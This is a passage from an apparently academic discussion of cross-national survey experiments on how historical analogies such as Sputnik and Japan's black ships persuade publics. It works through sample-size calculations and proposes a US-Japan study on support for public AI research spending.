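| Americans read about | Sputnik | Sputnik |
| Russians read about | Sputnik, in translation | The Soviet response to Hiroshima |
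| The result shows | How an American's comparison would fare in Russia | Whether Russians respond to a warning from their own past |
| The result leaves open | Whether Russians lacked knowledge, drew another lesson or took the other side | Whether a difference comes from the country or from the episode |

Using the same wording in every country helps a diplomat who wants to know how a speech in Washington will sound abroad. Changing the historical episode but keeping its lesson the same is better for finding out whether people in different countries reason from history in the same way. But the Russian text uses Hiroshima, which involved mass death, while nobody died in the Sputnik launch. Researchers can reduce such mismatches by trying several episodes in each country, though they can't eliminate them.

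### How many people a comparison needs

Blair and colleagues found that a president's historical comparison raised agreement with his choice by 7.4 percentage points. This figure is a starting point for calculating how large a study across countries would have to be. The usual standards are a 5 per cent test, which gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect, and 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists. To meet both, the true effect must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

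When about half of respondents agree with a statement, the variance of a single answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of a group of *n* people has a variance of 0.25/*n*. The difference between a group that read the comparison and one that did not has twice that, 0.5/*n*, so its standard error is √(0.5/*n*). Setting 0.074 equal to 2.80 times this and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 0.5 × 2.80² / 0.074² ≈ 716

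or 1,432 people in the two groups together. Several of the surveys above were larger than that in each country.

Now suppose that the comparison works half as well in a second country, where it raises agreement by 3.7 points. To show that the countries differ, researchers must compare two effects, which takes four groups. The chance errors of all four add up, so the variance is 4 × 0.25/*n* = 1/*n*. The difference they are looking for is also only 7.4 − 3.7 = 3.7 points. The calculation becomes

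*n* = 1 × 2.80² / 0.037² ≈ 5,730

in each group, or about 22,900 people. That is sixteen times the first total. Halving the difference multiplies the number needed by four, the extra chance error doubles it, and having four groups instead of two doubles it again.

The requirement falls quickly if the countries differ more:

| Effect in the first country | Effect in the second country | Difference | People per group | Total |
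|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7.4 points | +3.7 points | 3.7 points | 5,730 | 22,900 |
| +7.4 points | None | 7.4 points | 1,430 | 5,730 |
| +7.4 points | −7.4 points | 14.8 points | 360 | 1,430 |

An ordinary study could therefore detect that an analogy backfires abroad, but would usually miss that it is weaker there. If the effect were half as large in the second country, a study with 1,000 people in each country, divided into two groups, would detect the difference only about 13 per cent of the time. Some researchers who missed it would probably report that people in the two countries respond alike. The finding that information about targeting risks works similarly in four countries calls for the same caution, unless the samples were very large.

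All these totals are on the low side, because the 7.4 points are probably more than a comparison would achieve in ordinary politics, and because weighting a sample to match the population increases the chance error. Asking people their opinion before they read the text reduces that error, because researchers can then allow for where each person started. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the original, so the sample needed falls by about half. But people who have just given an opinion may stick to it, so it is better to ask a few weeks earlier.

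### A study that could answer the question

The United States and Japan would be a good pair to begin with, because researchers can ask political questions freely in both and Japan has its own counterpart to Sputnik. In 1853 American warships, some of them powered by steam, arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, and pressed Japan to open its ports. The Japanese called them the black ships, and people in Japan still use the term for a foreign arrival that forces change. After 1868 a new government rapidly built up industry, schools and the armed forces.

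Respondents would first complete a survey on several historical episodes, including Sputnik and the black ships. They would say in their own words what happened in each, what a country should learn from it, and whose position was most like their own country's today. They would also give their opinion on public spending on AI research. The survey would record their knowledge and views before any text had influenced them.

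Some weeks later, all of them would read that a foreign company had released an AI system far better than any of their own country's, and that their national leader proposed to double public spending on AI research. The text would not say which country the company came from. Otherwise Americans would respond partly to China, and Japanese readers of the black-ships version might notice that the foreigners in 1853 were American. The groups would differ only in the leader's justification:

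| Justification | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| A rival's sudden success calls for a large public effort | Yes | Yes |
| The same reason, with Sputnik as the example | Yes | Yes |
| The same reason, with the black ships as the example | No | Yes |

The second row is essential because it separates the effect of naming Sputnik from the effect of giving a reason, as Blair and colleagues tried to do in their third study. All respondents would then say whether they supported the spending, and whether their country should seek an international agreement to slow AI development. The second question would check whether the audience took a different lesson from the one the leader intended.

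The study would need about 40,100 respondents, with 5,730 in each of the seven groups, or around 20,500 in total if the earlier survey predicted later answers as well as in the example above. The full sample would be enough to detect an effect in Japan half the size of a 7.4-point effect in the United States. Within either country, it would also be enough to detect whether naming Sputnik adds as little as 2.6 points to the effect of the plain reason. Bilingual researchers should write the texts in both languages together, instead of translating a finished American version, and use a pilot to check that the answer scale has the same *λ* in both countries.

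If Sputnik persuaded Americans but not Japanese, and the black ships persuaded Japanese about as much as Sputnik persuaded Americans, the difference would come from the episode, not from how ready each public is to learn from history. If neither episode persuaded people more than the plain reason did, politicians would lose little by leaving history out of such speeches. Sputnik might also work equally well in both countries, even though the first survey showed that few Japanese knew much about it. That would support the suspicion, raised by Blair and colleagues' results, that a leader gains from sounding historically informed whether or not the audience remembers the event.

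Researchers could then use the same design in China, with the Opium Wars in place of the black ships. They would need official permission, which the pollsters working for Bode and colleagues did not get. They would also have to replace at least some direct questions with lists, which would require well over 5,730 people in each group.
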